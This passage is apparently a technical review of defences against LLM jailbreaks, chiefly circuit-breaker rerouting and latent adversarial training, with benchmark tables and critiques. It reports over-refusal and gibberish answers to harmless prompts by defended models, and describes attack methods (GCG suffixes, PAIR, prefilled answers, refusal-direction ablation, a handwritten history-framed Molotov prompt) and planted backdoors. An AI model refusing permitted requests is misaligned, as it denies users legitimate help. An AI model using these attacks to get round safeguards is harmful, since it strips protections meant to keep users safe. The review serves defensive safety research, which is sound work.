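The retain set supplies the text for the retain loss. It combines UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. For Llama 3, which already had refusal training, the researchers added examples of refusals. Leaving out the refusals lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 2.5% to 0.6%, but also made the model less capable.

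Llama 3's refusals also made it harder to build the circuit breaker set. If a training text opens with a harmful request, the model's hidden states may already reflect refusal when the harmful answer begins. A successful attack produces different states because it has bypassed the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful requests and kept the answers, which brings the hidden states closer to those after a successful attack. Adding these examples cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

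Deleting the requests probably also protects the model's refusals. The rerouting loss covers the user's text as well as the answer, so if the requests were left in, training would disrupt the hidden states the model uses to recognise harmful requests, and the model might stop refusing them.

### The loss and its schedule

Each training step draws one batch from each dataset and runs both through the frozen model, which gives h, and the model with its adapter, which gives h′. For harmful text, the loss is

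Rerouting loss = ReLU( cos(h′, h) )

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If h is (3, 4), some possible values are:

| h′ | Cosine with h | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, training would keep pushing h′ until it pointed in the opposite direction from h. That would defeat the purpose, because a reversed vector still contains all the information in the original, and later layers might learn to use it. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so many directions are orthogonal to h, and the loss does not favour any of them.

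At the start of training, h′ equals h, so the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. In exact arithmetic, the rerouting loss would therefore never change the adapter. Presumably small rounding errors are enough to get training going.

For text from the retain set, the loss is the usual retain loss, ‖ h′ − h ‖, which penalizes changes in the hidden state's length as well as its direction. For example, stretching a hidden state from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4) leaves its cosine similarity with the original at 1 but gives a retain loss of 0.5.

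The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. With the Llama 3 settings, α = 10 and T = 150, the weights are:

| Step | Weight of rerouting loss | Weight of retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

Training therefore begins by disrupting the harmful states, with little weight on preserving ordinary behaviour, and gradually increases that weight. The two losses have equal weights at the end, but they can still affect training unequally because the rerouting loss can never exceed 1 for a given hidden state, while the retain loss has no upper limit.

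Zou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, using α = 5 for Mistral. They targeted layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in all the linear layers of transformer layers 0 through 20. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. They also tried other losses, including some with random target vectors, but preferred the cosine loss for its balance of robustness and capability.

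To see how training had changed the models, they gave them the opening words of a harmful answer and compared their hidden states with those of the original models. From layer 10 onward, the cosine similarity dropped sharply while the models were still reading those words. When they disguised the spelling of a key word, Mistral's hidden states changed only after it began generating text. The norms of the hidden states also often increased greatly, although the loss does not reward this.

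### Attack success on Mistral and Llama 3

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions that they had not used in training. HarmBench's classifier classified the answers, and the researchers checked its results by hand. The table shows results for seven conditions and the average of all ten.

| Condition | Mistral, original | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, rerouted |
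|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Translated requests | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Requests refined by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steered hidden states | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
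| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Rerouting reduced successful attacks by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. PAIR was the most effective attack on the rerouted Mistral, still succeeding almost a quarter of the time.

The last three conditions in the table require more control over a model than an ordinary chat user has, and they account for two thirds of Llama 3's original average of 38.1%. Without them, rerouting lowers the average from 17.8% to 2.4%. The relative improvement is similar, but the original model was much less vulnerable to ordinary users than the full average suggests.

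The paper also compares rerouting with R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against rerouted Mistral, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time, and the average success rate was 31.7%. This supports the argument that adversarial training transfers poorly to new attacks. R2D2 also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the original Mistral chat model, but it comes from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

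Another model in the paper, Cygnet, had an average attack success rate of 0.8%. It combines rerouting with other methods of controlling hidden states, so its score is weak evidence for rerouting alone.

Later, stronger tests found rerouted models less robust than first reported. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) showed this for the public Llama 3 version. Measured robustness also depends heavily on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. On one test of 80 harmful behaviours, HarmBench's classifier counted 11 successful attacks against the rerouted model, while a second judge, StrongREJECT, counted 3. Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier tends to judge a response by its first few words, even if the rest is incoherent. Rerouted models often begin to comply and then become incoherent,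 so this classifier can overstate the harm.

### Ordinary requests and abilities

Rerouting hardly changed the models' scores on general tests. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, and Llama 3's fell from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama 3. Both models dropped most on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by about two points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, barely moved.

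To measure unnecessary refusals, Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A rerouted model can fail by writing nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase, so they also counted an answer as a refusal if its text was improbable enough.

| Model | Original | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 6.2% |

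At these rates, refusals rose from 10 to 17 requests for Mistral, which could be due to chance, and from 11 to 31 for Llama 3, which probably is not. Rerouted Llama 3 still refused far less often than Claude 3 Opus, which refused 20.6% of the same requests.

### Images and function calls

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about images. They left the part that processes images unchanged and trained adapters in layers 14 to 16 of its language model, with layer 16 as the target. They tested the model on 133 harmful requests that each referred to an image. In a second version of the test, they altered the images to make the model comply.

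A separate experiment tested whether Llama 3 would carry out harmful actions by calling functions. For example, one of the 100 requests was to email someone a false claim that they had won a lottery. In another version, the model had to begin its response with the function's name, which made refusing harder. For this experiment, the researchers added harmful and harmless function calls to the training data.

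The table compares rerouting with a safety prompt, an instruction to avoid harmful responses. Lower compliance and higher ability scores are better.

| Test | Original | Safety prompt | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: compliance, unaltered | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Images: compliance, altered | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| Images: MMMU ability score | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Images: LLaVA-Wild ability score | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |
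| Functions: compliance, free choice | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Functions: compliance, forced call | 82% | 78% | 14% |
| Functions: Berkeley ability score | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

The safety prompt helped when nobody was attacking the model but was almost useless under attack. Rerouting kept most of its effect under attack. Given altered images, the rerouted model still complied with 22.9% of requests about illegal activity and 18.5% of those about fraud, but with none about malware or hate speech.

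The function-calling test is small and checks individual calls. An agent working on a long task can cause harm through a series of calls that each look innocent, and these experiments do not show whether rerouting would prevent this.

### Harms missing from the training data

Rerouting seems to need training examples of each kind of harm, though not of each attack. Zou and colleagues divided the circuit breaker set into six categories, trained a separate Llama 3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was robust in the category it had trained on. In the other categories, protection depended largely on how closely the test resembled the training data. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, generalized better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category.

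The paper suggests that a different circuit breaker set might also reduce dishonesty or power-seeking, but doesn't test this. Dishonesty would be harder because a lie usually looks like any other statement without its context. For example, "The grade was a B+" is a lie only if the grade was something else. For Llama 3, rerouting deletes the request, which works because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the request was. A training set for honesty would have to keep that context.

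### Stopping harmful answers with a probe

If the original model's hidden states already show that an answer is harmful, a developer could monitor those states instead of changing the weights. Zou and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, one linear and one a small neural network, on the same two datasets to distinguish harmful from harmless text. The probes used hidden states from layer 16 of Mistral and the final layer of Llama 3. The probe checked every token as the original model wrote an answer. If it flagged one as harmful, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal.

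The researchers set the probes' thresholds so that the probes interrupted about as many harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted models refused. They then compared the methods under five conditions, and the table gives the mean attack success rate across them.

| Model | Original | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.4% | 17.2% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
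| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

(The paper prints an average of 19.0% for the linear probe on Mistral, but its five rates average 17.2%.)

The neural-network probe achieved about 96% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral, where it did better than rerouting in two of the five conditions, and 87% on Llama 3. So most of rerouting's benefit doesn't depend on changing the hidden states. The original model already represents harmful answers differently from harmless ones, but this difference doesn't stop it from producing them.

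Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found further evidence of this in newer models. Some attacks kept the model from detecting that a request was harmful while it read the prompt, but its hidden states reflected the harm while it wrote the answer. The signal was weaker when the attack disguised the request as code, so a probe may have trouble detecting such cases.

A probe has practical advantages over rerouting for a company that runs a model on its own servers. It leaves the model's abilities intact, and users see a clear refusal instead of nonsense. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the probe, whereas rerouting is trained into the weights.

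The comparison also somewhat favours the probes, because the attackers could optimise directly against the rerouted model but did not know about the probes or try to fool them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using both methods together. For instance, a probe could detect when rerouting has scrambled the hidden states, and the nonsense could then be replaced with a refusal.

*SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, tested rerouting and a guard that reads hidden states against 13 attacks on Mistral and Llama 3. On average, the guard blocked 88% of attacks on Mistral and 92% on Llama 3, while rerouting blocked 71% and 77%. But on Mistral the guard blocked only 20% of translated requests, compared with 86% for rerouting, and only 32% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 63%.

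Rerouting also used no extra memory and added 0.2 seconds per request, while the guard needed about 5.9 gigabytes of additional memory and 3.2 seconds per request. These results support combining the two defences, since each covers weaknesses of the other.

### Rerouting as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose new defences now often compare them with rerouting. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested both the public rerouted models and versions they trained themselves. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to multi-turn conversations, which the original paper had not covered. Chua and colleagues trained their own rerouted versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

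| Study | Model | Original | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefpour and colleagues, eight attacks | Mistral-7B, public version | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| | Mistral-7B, retrained | 60.6% | 19.2% |
| | Llama 3 8B, public version | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| | Llama 3 8B, retrained | 34.0% | 8.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, one multi-turn attack | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 16.5% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.0% | 15.5% |
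| Chua and colleagues, four attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 12.0% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.2% | 50.9% |

Rerouting reduced attack success by at least two thirds in every row except the last. In *X-Boundary*, rerouting worked well on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, so Qwen itself is probably not the reason for the exception. The two studies used different attacks and training data, and settings that suit Llama may need more adjustment for other models. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

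The new methods usually blocked more attacks, but sometimes made models much less capable or much more likely to refuse harmless questions. Yousefpour and colleagues' RepBend cut the average attack success rate to about 3% on both of their main models. But Simko and colleagues found that the public RepBend version of Llama 3 solved only 49% of school mathematics problems, compared with 75% for both the original and the rerouted model. When Chua and colleagues retrained RepBend on Qwen, it refused every harmless question in XSTest. Their own method, HARC, did better than rerouting on both of their models without increasing refusals on that test.

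Rerouting's side effects are larger than the WildChat results suggest. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the public rerouted version of Llama 3 on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble attacks. It complied with 52.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for the original model. The two models were almost equal on XSTest, but the rerouted model's retain set had included XSTest. Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own rerouted version, which complied with 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts and was nearly as robust as the public one. Their training data included harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so better retain data can evidently prevent much of the drop in compliance, at least on similar prompts.

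Lu and colleagues saw a comparable problem after training Llama 3 on multi-turn attacks. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 14% to 52% on PHTest. WildChat contains ordinary conversations, so few of its harmless requests could be mistaken for harmful ones.

The loss helps explain these refusals. It moves the hidden states of harmful text away from their original values and keeps those of retained text close to theirs, but it has no term that separates the two groups. A harmless question about the health effects of a drug can therefore have hidden states close to those of a harmful answer, and training may disrupt both. Lu and colleagues added such a term, along with borderline harmless examples. Attack success stayed about the same on Llama 3, while refusals returned to 8% on OR-Bench and fell to 29% on PHTest.

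Counting refusals can also hide the damage. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found that rerouting stopped nearly all attacks developed on other models, but that 77.1% of Llama 3's answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts were gibberish, as were 22.1% of Mistral's. Llama 3's refusal rate on these prompts fell by 48.6 percentage points, which would look like an improvement if measured alone. Its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18, so that test didn't reveal most of the problem either. Chua and colleagues found almost no increase in refusals on either of their tests, but refusal rates alone can't rule out garbled answers.

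Developers who publish a model's weights also need to know whether its safeguards survive further training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used rerouting to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons and compared it with removing such material from the pretraining data. The two approaches were about equally effective as long as nobody changed the weights. They also complemented each other, because a model that had never seen the material could still use it when a prompt supplied it, and rerouting made the model worse at doing so. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the rerouting, even with latent adversarial training added. The same fine-tuning did not produce the knowledge in models trained without the material.

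## Targeted latent adversarial training compared with rerouting

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on a model's hidden states but sets no target for them. During training, an optimization procedure called the adversary alters the hidden states to draw out a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed the targeted version, in which the adversary optimizes for a specific harmful answer.

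Sheshadri and colleagues start from evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, so a new attack can still bring them out. Ordinary adversarial training has to find text that does this. An adversary with access to the hidden states doesn't need to find such text, and they hypothesize that training against it removes more of the underlying ability than ordinary adversarial training does.

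*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2025) describes the untargeted version, which searches for changes that make the desired answer less probable, whatever the model produces instead. Casper and colleagues used it to remove backdoors and to defend against types of attack absent from training, in image classification, text classification and text generation.

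### The inner and outer steps

Each training example for targeted LAT consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The lower layers turn the request into hidden states h. In the inner step, the adversary looks for a perturbation δ, a vector to add to h, that lowers

Attack loss = −log P(harmful answer, given h + δ) − log(1 − P(refusal, given h + δ))

The length of δ may not exceed a bound ε. In the outer step, the optimizer keeps δ in place and changes the model's weights to lower

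Defence loss = −log P(refusal, given h + δ) − log(1 − P(harmful answer, given h + δ))

Each batch needs a new perturbation δ, because the best attack depends on both the request and the current weights. The adversary finds δ by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of the attack loss and shortens δ whenever it grows longer than ε. Without this bound, the adversary could overwrite the request entirely, leaving the model nothing harmful to recognise.

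Suppose a toy model can only refuse or give the harmful answer, and it refuses with probability σ(s), where s is a single number in its hidden state. Let s be 2 for some harmful request, and let ε be 3.

| Stage | s | Probability of refusal | Defence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no perturbation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Before training, with perturbation | −1 | 0.27 | 2.63 |
| After training, with perturbation | 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

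In the last row, training has raised s from 2 to 6, so subtracting 3 no longer changes the answer. But if training added 4 to s for every request, a harmless request with an s of −3 would rise to 1, and the model would refuse it 73% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a loss on harmless requests without any perturbation. For Llama 2 they used ordinary cross-entropy on good answers. For Llama 3 they penalized moving the output probabilities away from those of the frozen model, which generally worked better than cross-entropy.

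The adversary perturbs only the request tokens, because the attack and defence losses use different answers and a perturbation fitted to the tokens of the harmful answer would make little sense on those of the refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers than just one, and settled on four layers spaced evenly through the model, each with its own bound on the perturbation.

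*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a later implementation that perturbs the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a bound of 6.0 and 16 inner steps. The outer step trains rank-64 adapters, and the whole run takes 500 steps.

LAT perturbs the model's hidden states but computes its loss from the model's outputs. Rerouting uses no adversary, and its loss compares hidden states and ignores what the model would write. LAT therefore trains the model to write a refusal, whereas rerouting doesn't specify what the model writes once its hidden states have changed, so users often see nonsense.

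### Results on refusals

Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, building up the method in three steps. Refusal training uses the defence loss without any perturbation. Embedding-space adversarial training adds an adversary that perturbs the vectors entering the first layer. In the full method, the adversary also perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. On Llama 2, they also trained with R2D2, which uses GCG to search for adversarial text during training.

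They tested the models with plain harmful requests and five attacks: PAIR, GCG, AutoPrompt (an older method of optimising text), starting the model's answer for it, and GCG combined with a long prompt of compliance examples. The table gives the mean success rate over these six conditions, as scored by two judges, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Compute is the number of forward and backward passes relative to refusal training.

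| Model | Training | Success, StrongREJECT | Success, HarmBench classifier | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 15.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% | 0 |
| | Refusal training | 11.2% | 30.4% | 45.6% | 1 |
| | R2D2 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 44.1% | 6,558 |
| | Refusal and embedding-space training | 1.7% | 7.2% | 44.8% | 9 |
| | Both, with targeted LAT | 1.1% | 3.6% | 45.4% | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 19.6% | 42.7% | 63.8% | 0 |
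| | Refusal training | 6.0% | 18.1% | 63.9% | 1 |
| | Both, with untargeted LAT | 9.3% | – | 63.6% | 9 |
| | Both, with targeted LAT | 1.8% | 3.6% | 61.3% | 9 |

The full method had the lowest attack success rate on both models. But refusal training alone, with a ninth of the compute, achieved 77% of that method's reduction on Llama 3 as measured by StrongREJECT, and 63% as measured by HarmBench's classifier. On Llama 2 it achieved only about 30%. Against PAIR on Llama 3, the success rate measured by StrongREJECT rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after refusal training alone, compared with 3.3% after LAT.

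Perturbing the hidden layers contributed less than one might infer from the final scores. On Llama 2, embedding-space training alone lowered the average attack success rate to 1.7%, as scored by StrongREJECT, and LAT lowered it by only another 0.6 points. With HarmBench's classifier, LAT halved the rate that remained after embedding-space training, mainly because PAIR's success rate fell from 17.7% to 5.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report embedding-space training without LAT on Llama 3, so the benefit of perturbing that model's hidden layers is unknown.

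Untargeted LAT did worse on Llama 3 than plain refusal training, mostly because of one attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The model complied with this attack 37.5% of the time after untargeted LAT, compared with 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after targeted LAT. Making a refusal more probable evidently gives little protection once the answer has started with something else.

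Targeted LAT made the models slightly less capable. Llama 3's MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 0.9 over three training runs. Llama 2's fell by only one point, but its score on MT-Bench conversations fell from 0.63 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with refusal training alone, neither model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by more than two tenths of a point. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so this test would have missed garbled answers.

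LAT needs far less compute than R2D2, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. But it is harder to set up than one might expect from its low compute use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training could become numerically unstable. They also got past the Llama 3 model's defences with a handwritten prompt that presented a question about making Molotov cocktails as school history.

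### Removing backdoors

Adversarial training works poorly against backdoors, in which a trigger, such as a particular phrase, switches a model to harmful behaviour. Developers who don't know the trigger can't put it in the training data. LAT doesn't need the trigger, because the adversary can search for a change in the hidden states that has the same effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. They trained each model with DPO, with and without LAT, on data that did not contain the triggers. A reward model then scored the answers for harmlessness.

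| Training | Mean reward with trigger | Mean reward without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original backdoored models | −9.3 | 2.2 |
| DPO | −6.3 | 4.0 |
| DPO with LAT | 1.9 | 3.9 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoor behaviour in place and made one backdoor slightly worse. With LAT, the answers to triggered prompts were nearly as harmless as the original models' answers to ordinary prompts. MMLU accuracy was at most about a point lower than with DPO alone.

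The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues does not fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behaviour until they see a trigger. Every backdoor they tested produced harmful answers of a kind that also appeared in the training data, which gave the adversary a rough target. A model might have a backdoor for behaviour that nobody thought to include in that data, such as subtly sabotaging code.

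### Why the two papers' scores cannot be compared

Sheshadri and colleagues list a comparison with rerouting as future work, and they still do in their July 2025 revision. Both their paper and the one by Zou and colleagues test Llama 3 8B, but the published results are hard to compare because the scores differ even for the original model, before either method is applied. When the attacker writes the start of the answer, the original model complies 84.9% of the time in the paper by Zou and colleagues and 48.8% of the time in the one by Sheshadri and colleagues.

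An appendix to the LAT paper helps explain the difference by repeating the scoring with HarmBench's classifier, the judge Zou and colleagues used. The table covers the four conditions both papers tested. Each cell gives the success rate before and after training.

| Condition | LAT, StrongREJECT | LAT, HarmBench classifier | Rerouting, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6%, 0.0% | 10.4%, 0.0% | 12.4%, 1.2% |
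| PAIR | 8.9%, 3.3% | 54.0%, 9.3% | 18.7%, 7.5% |
| GCG | 19.7%, 0.9% | 59.6%, 2.1% | 44.5%, 2.5% |
| Answer already begun | 48.8%, 6.8% | 72.9%, 10.1% | 84.9%, 3.3% |
| Average | 21.5%, 2.8% | 49.2%, 5.4% | 40.1%, 3.6% |

Changing the judge raises the 48.8% to 72.9%, which accounts for two thirds of the gap between the papers. The remaining 12 points must come from other differences. For example, Zou and colleagues began each answer with a sentence restating the request, followed by a colon and two line breaks, and found that this punctuation made the attack stronger.

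No single correction would make the two papers' results agree, because with the same judge, the original model looks safer in the LAT paper than in the rerouting paper when the answer has already been started for it, but considerably less safe under PAIR and GCG. Zou and colleagues checked the classifier's results by hand, which may have removed some false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked some results by hand, and estimate that in some cases most of the successes counted by StrongREJECT, the stricter judge, were not real.

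Which method appears better depends on the judge. After training, LAT's average is lower than rerouting's when StrongREJECT scores it and higher when HarmBench's classifier does. The three reductions relative to the original model are 87%, 89% and 91%, too close to favour either method.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and both do so accurately. The probability being estimated depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and what the attacker can do. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

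Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If an attack works 10% of the time, an attacker who can try ten times and keep the best result will succeed about 65% of the time, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The overall averages in the LAT and rerouting papers aren't either, because they cover different attacks. Rerouting's 3.8% covers ten conditions, including attacks on the model's input vectors and hidden states, while LAT's 1.8% covers six conditions that use only text.

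Changes in capability are somewhat easier to compare, because a multiple-choice test has a fixed answer key. Llama 3 lost 2.5 points on MMLU with LAT and 0.6 with rerouting. The tests were not quite identical, since the original model scored 63.8% in one paper and 65.6% in the other, but the evidence favours rerouting on capability. However, MMLU would not reveal the garbled answers to harmless questions that later studies found in rerouted models.

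### Attacks that remove refusal

A fair comparison has to test both methods against the same attacks, with the same judge. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) did this for attackers who have a model's weights and want to remove its refusals without training it. Its baselines on Llama 3 8B included rerouting, LAT and RepBend.

The basic attack averages a model's hidden states over harmful requests, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and removes the resulting direction from every hidden state while the model runs. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This attack made the original Llama 3 comply with 85% of harmful requests. The trained defences largely withstood it, as did a new method from Muhamed and colleagues, which cut compliance to 1.8%. Their method changes a few of the model's neurons so that harmful requests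 also produce a large signal in a harmless direction. The attacker then removes this decoy direction instead of the one that matters for refusal.

The trained defences did much worse when the attacker adapted by removing one direction, recomputing the remaining difference between harmful and harmless requests, removing that too, and repeating. The model with the best trained defence then complied with 58% of harmful requests in the worst case, so the models trained with rerouting and LAT must each have complied with at least that many. The decoy method did slightly worse, at 65%, but training one of the other defences took 30 to 450 times as much compute as one run of it.

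These results show a serious limitation for models with public weights. The attack requires no training, and people have already published thousands of models whose refusals they removed with similar techniques. The attack matters much less for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, since they can't edit its hidden states.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compared LAT with supervised safety fine-tuning and embedding-space adversarial training. LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests more strongly in two directions, and a refusal direction computed from the LAT model made a more effective attack than directions computed from the other models. Training against many small perturbations may have given the model a stronger refusal signal that is also easier to locate, which could explain why such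 attacks work against LAT.

Rerouting should depend less on refusal, because it is meant to disrupt a harmful answer after refusal has failed. But the attack removes whatever separates harmful from harmless requests, which may include the signals that trigger the disruption. Wertheizer and colleagues also cite work by Schwinn and Geisler showing that attacks on a model's input vectors can get around rerouting and similar defences. LAT trains against perturbations of this general kind, so it might resist such attacks better, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested it only with text.

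### A conflicting result on optimised text

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compares a new defence with both methods on 100 prompts produced by GCG, using a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge. The original Llama 3 gave safe responses to 84% of the prompts, but the rerouted model did so for only 65%. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This result contradicts the sharp drop in GCG's success rate that Zou and colleagues found on this model.

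The new result may not be reliable. *From Detection to Refusal* says that rerouting maps adversarial inputs to a fixed refusal direction, which rerouting's loss does not do, and it expands LAT as "Linear Adversarial Training" instead of "latent adversarial training". The experiment may therefore not have reproduced either method faithfully. The judge could also have affected the result if it counted garbled answers as unsafe because they began by complying. Checking the answers by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

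### Combining the two approaches

LAT can also strengthen a loss on hidden states, because the adversary does not depend on how the outer step scores the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this with representation misdirection, which is closely related to rerouting. Here the target for dangerous text is a fixed random vector u, multiplied by a constant c. With the adversary's perturbation added, the loss for each token of that text is

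Loss = ‖ h′ + δ − cu ‖²

In the inner step, the adversary perturbs an earlier layer to make the model more likely to output the dangerous text. The outer step trains the model to move its hidden states to the random vector despite this perturbation. The usual retain loss covers ordinary text.

Zephyr-7B was trained to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity and tested with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The model was then trained up to 20 times on the same two examples in an attempt to restore the knowledge.

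| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 43.2% | – | – | 59.9% |
| Representation misdirection | 31.9% | 28.4% | 50.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Representation misdirection with LAT | 25.0% | 24.4% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 58.0% |

With latent adversarial training (LAT), the model did no better than guessing, and its MMLU score fell by 1.2 points. But two examples restored almost half of the lost biology score, compared with 60% without LAT, so the training made the knowledge harder to recover but did not erase it.

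*Deep Ignorance* chose rerouting because earlier tests had found it the most resistant to tampering, and added LAT in the hope of improving it further. The adversary perturbed layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and took four inner steps for each training step. Fine-tuning undid even this combination, which is less surprising given the Zephyr experiment, where LAT slowed recovery but did not prevent it. LAT's adversary perturbs hidden states while the weights stay fixed, which does not prepare a model for an attacker who changes the weights.

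## Restoring refusals in reasoning models

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Developers usually make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, by training ordinary language models on worked solutions. One such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B below), gave harmful answers to 33% of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair called SafeReAct, which trains an adapter to move the model's hidden states on harmful prompts toward those of a safer version of the same model.

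### Evidence that the refusals are hidden

Li and colleagues argue that reasoning training leaves a model's safety mechanism in place, but that the strengthened reasoning mechanism masks it. Their first evidence is that adding safety instructions or examples to the prompt can reduce harmful answers. The most effective prompt, which included a few demonstrations, cut R1-8B's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 33% to 17%, and that of R1-7B, a similar model built on Qwen, from 45% to 23%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, both models' rates fell from 29% to 1%. However, both models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 11 percentage points.

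This trade-off suggested that reasoning might be suppressing refusals, so the researchers removed the parts of the model that reasoning uses most. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of the input it receives:

Score = |W| × ‖X‖

A weight of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 4 = 2 on reasoning problems if its input has a norm of 4 there, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on safety data if its input has a norm of 0.2. The researchers removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety data. Both models then gave far fewer harmful answers, whereas removing a random 20% of the weights made little difference.

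The pruning result is weaker evidence than it looks. The safety data came from AdvBench, and the researchers chose the two cut-offs using the pruned model's results on JailbreakBench, so neither benchmark was an independent test of the pruning. A pruned model that could no longer write useful answers would also count as safe. The random control only partly addresses this, because the targeted pruning could have removed between 10% and 40% of the weights, depending on how much the two rankings overlapped.

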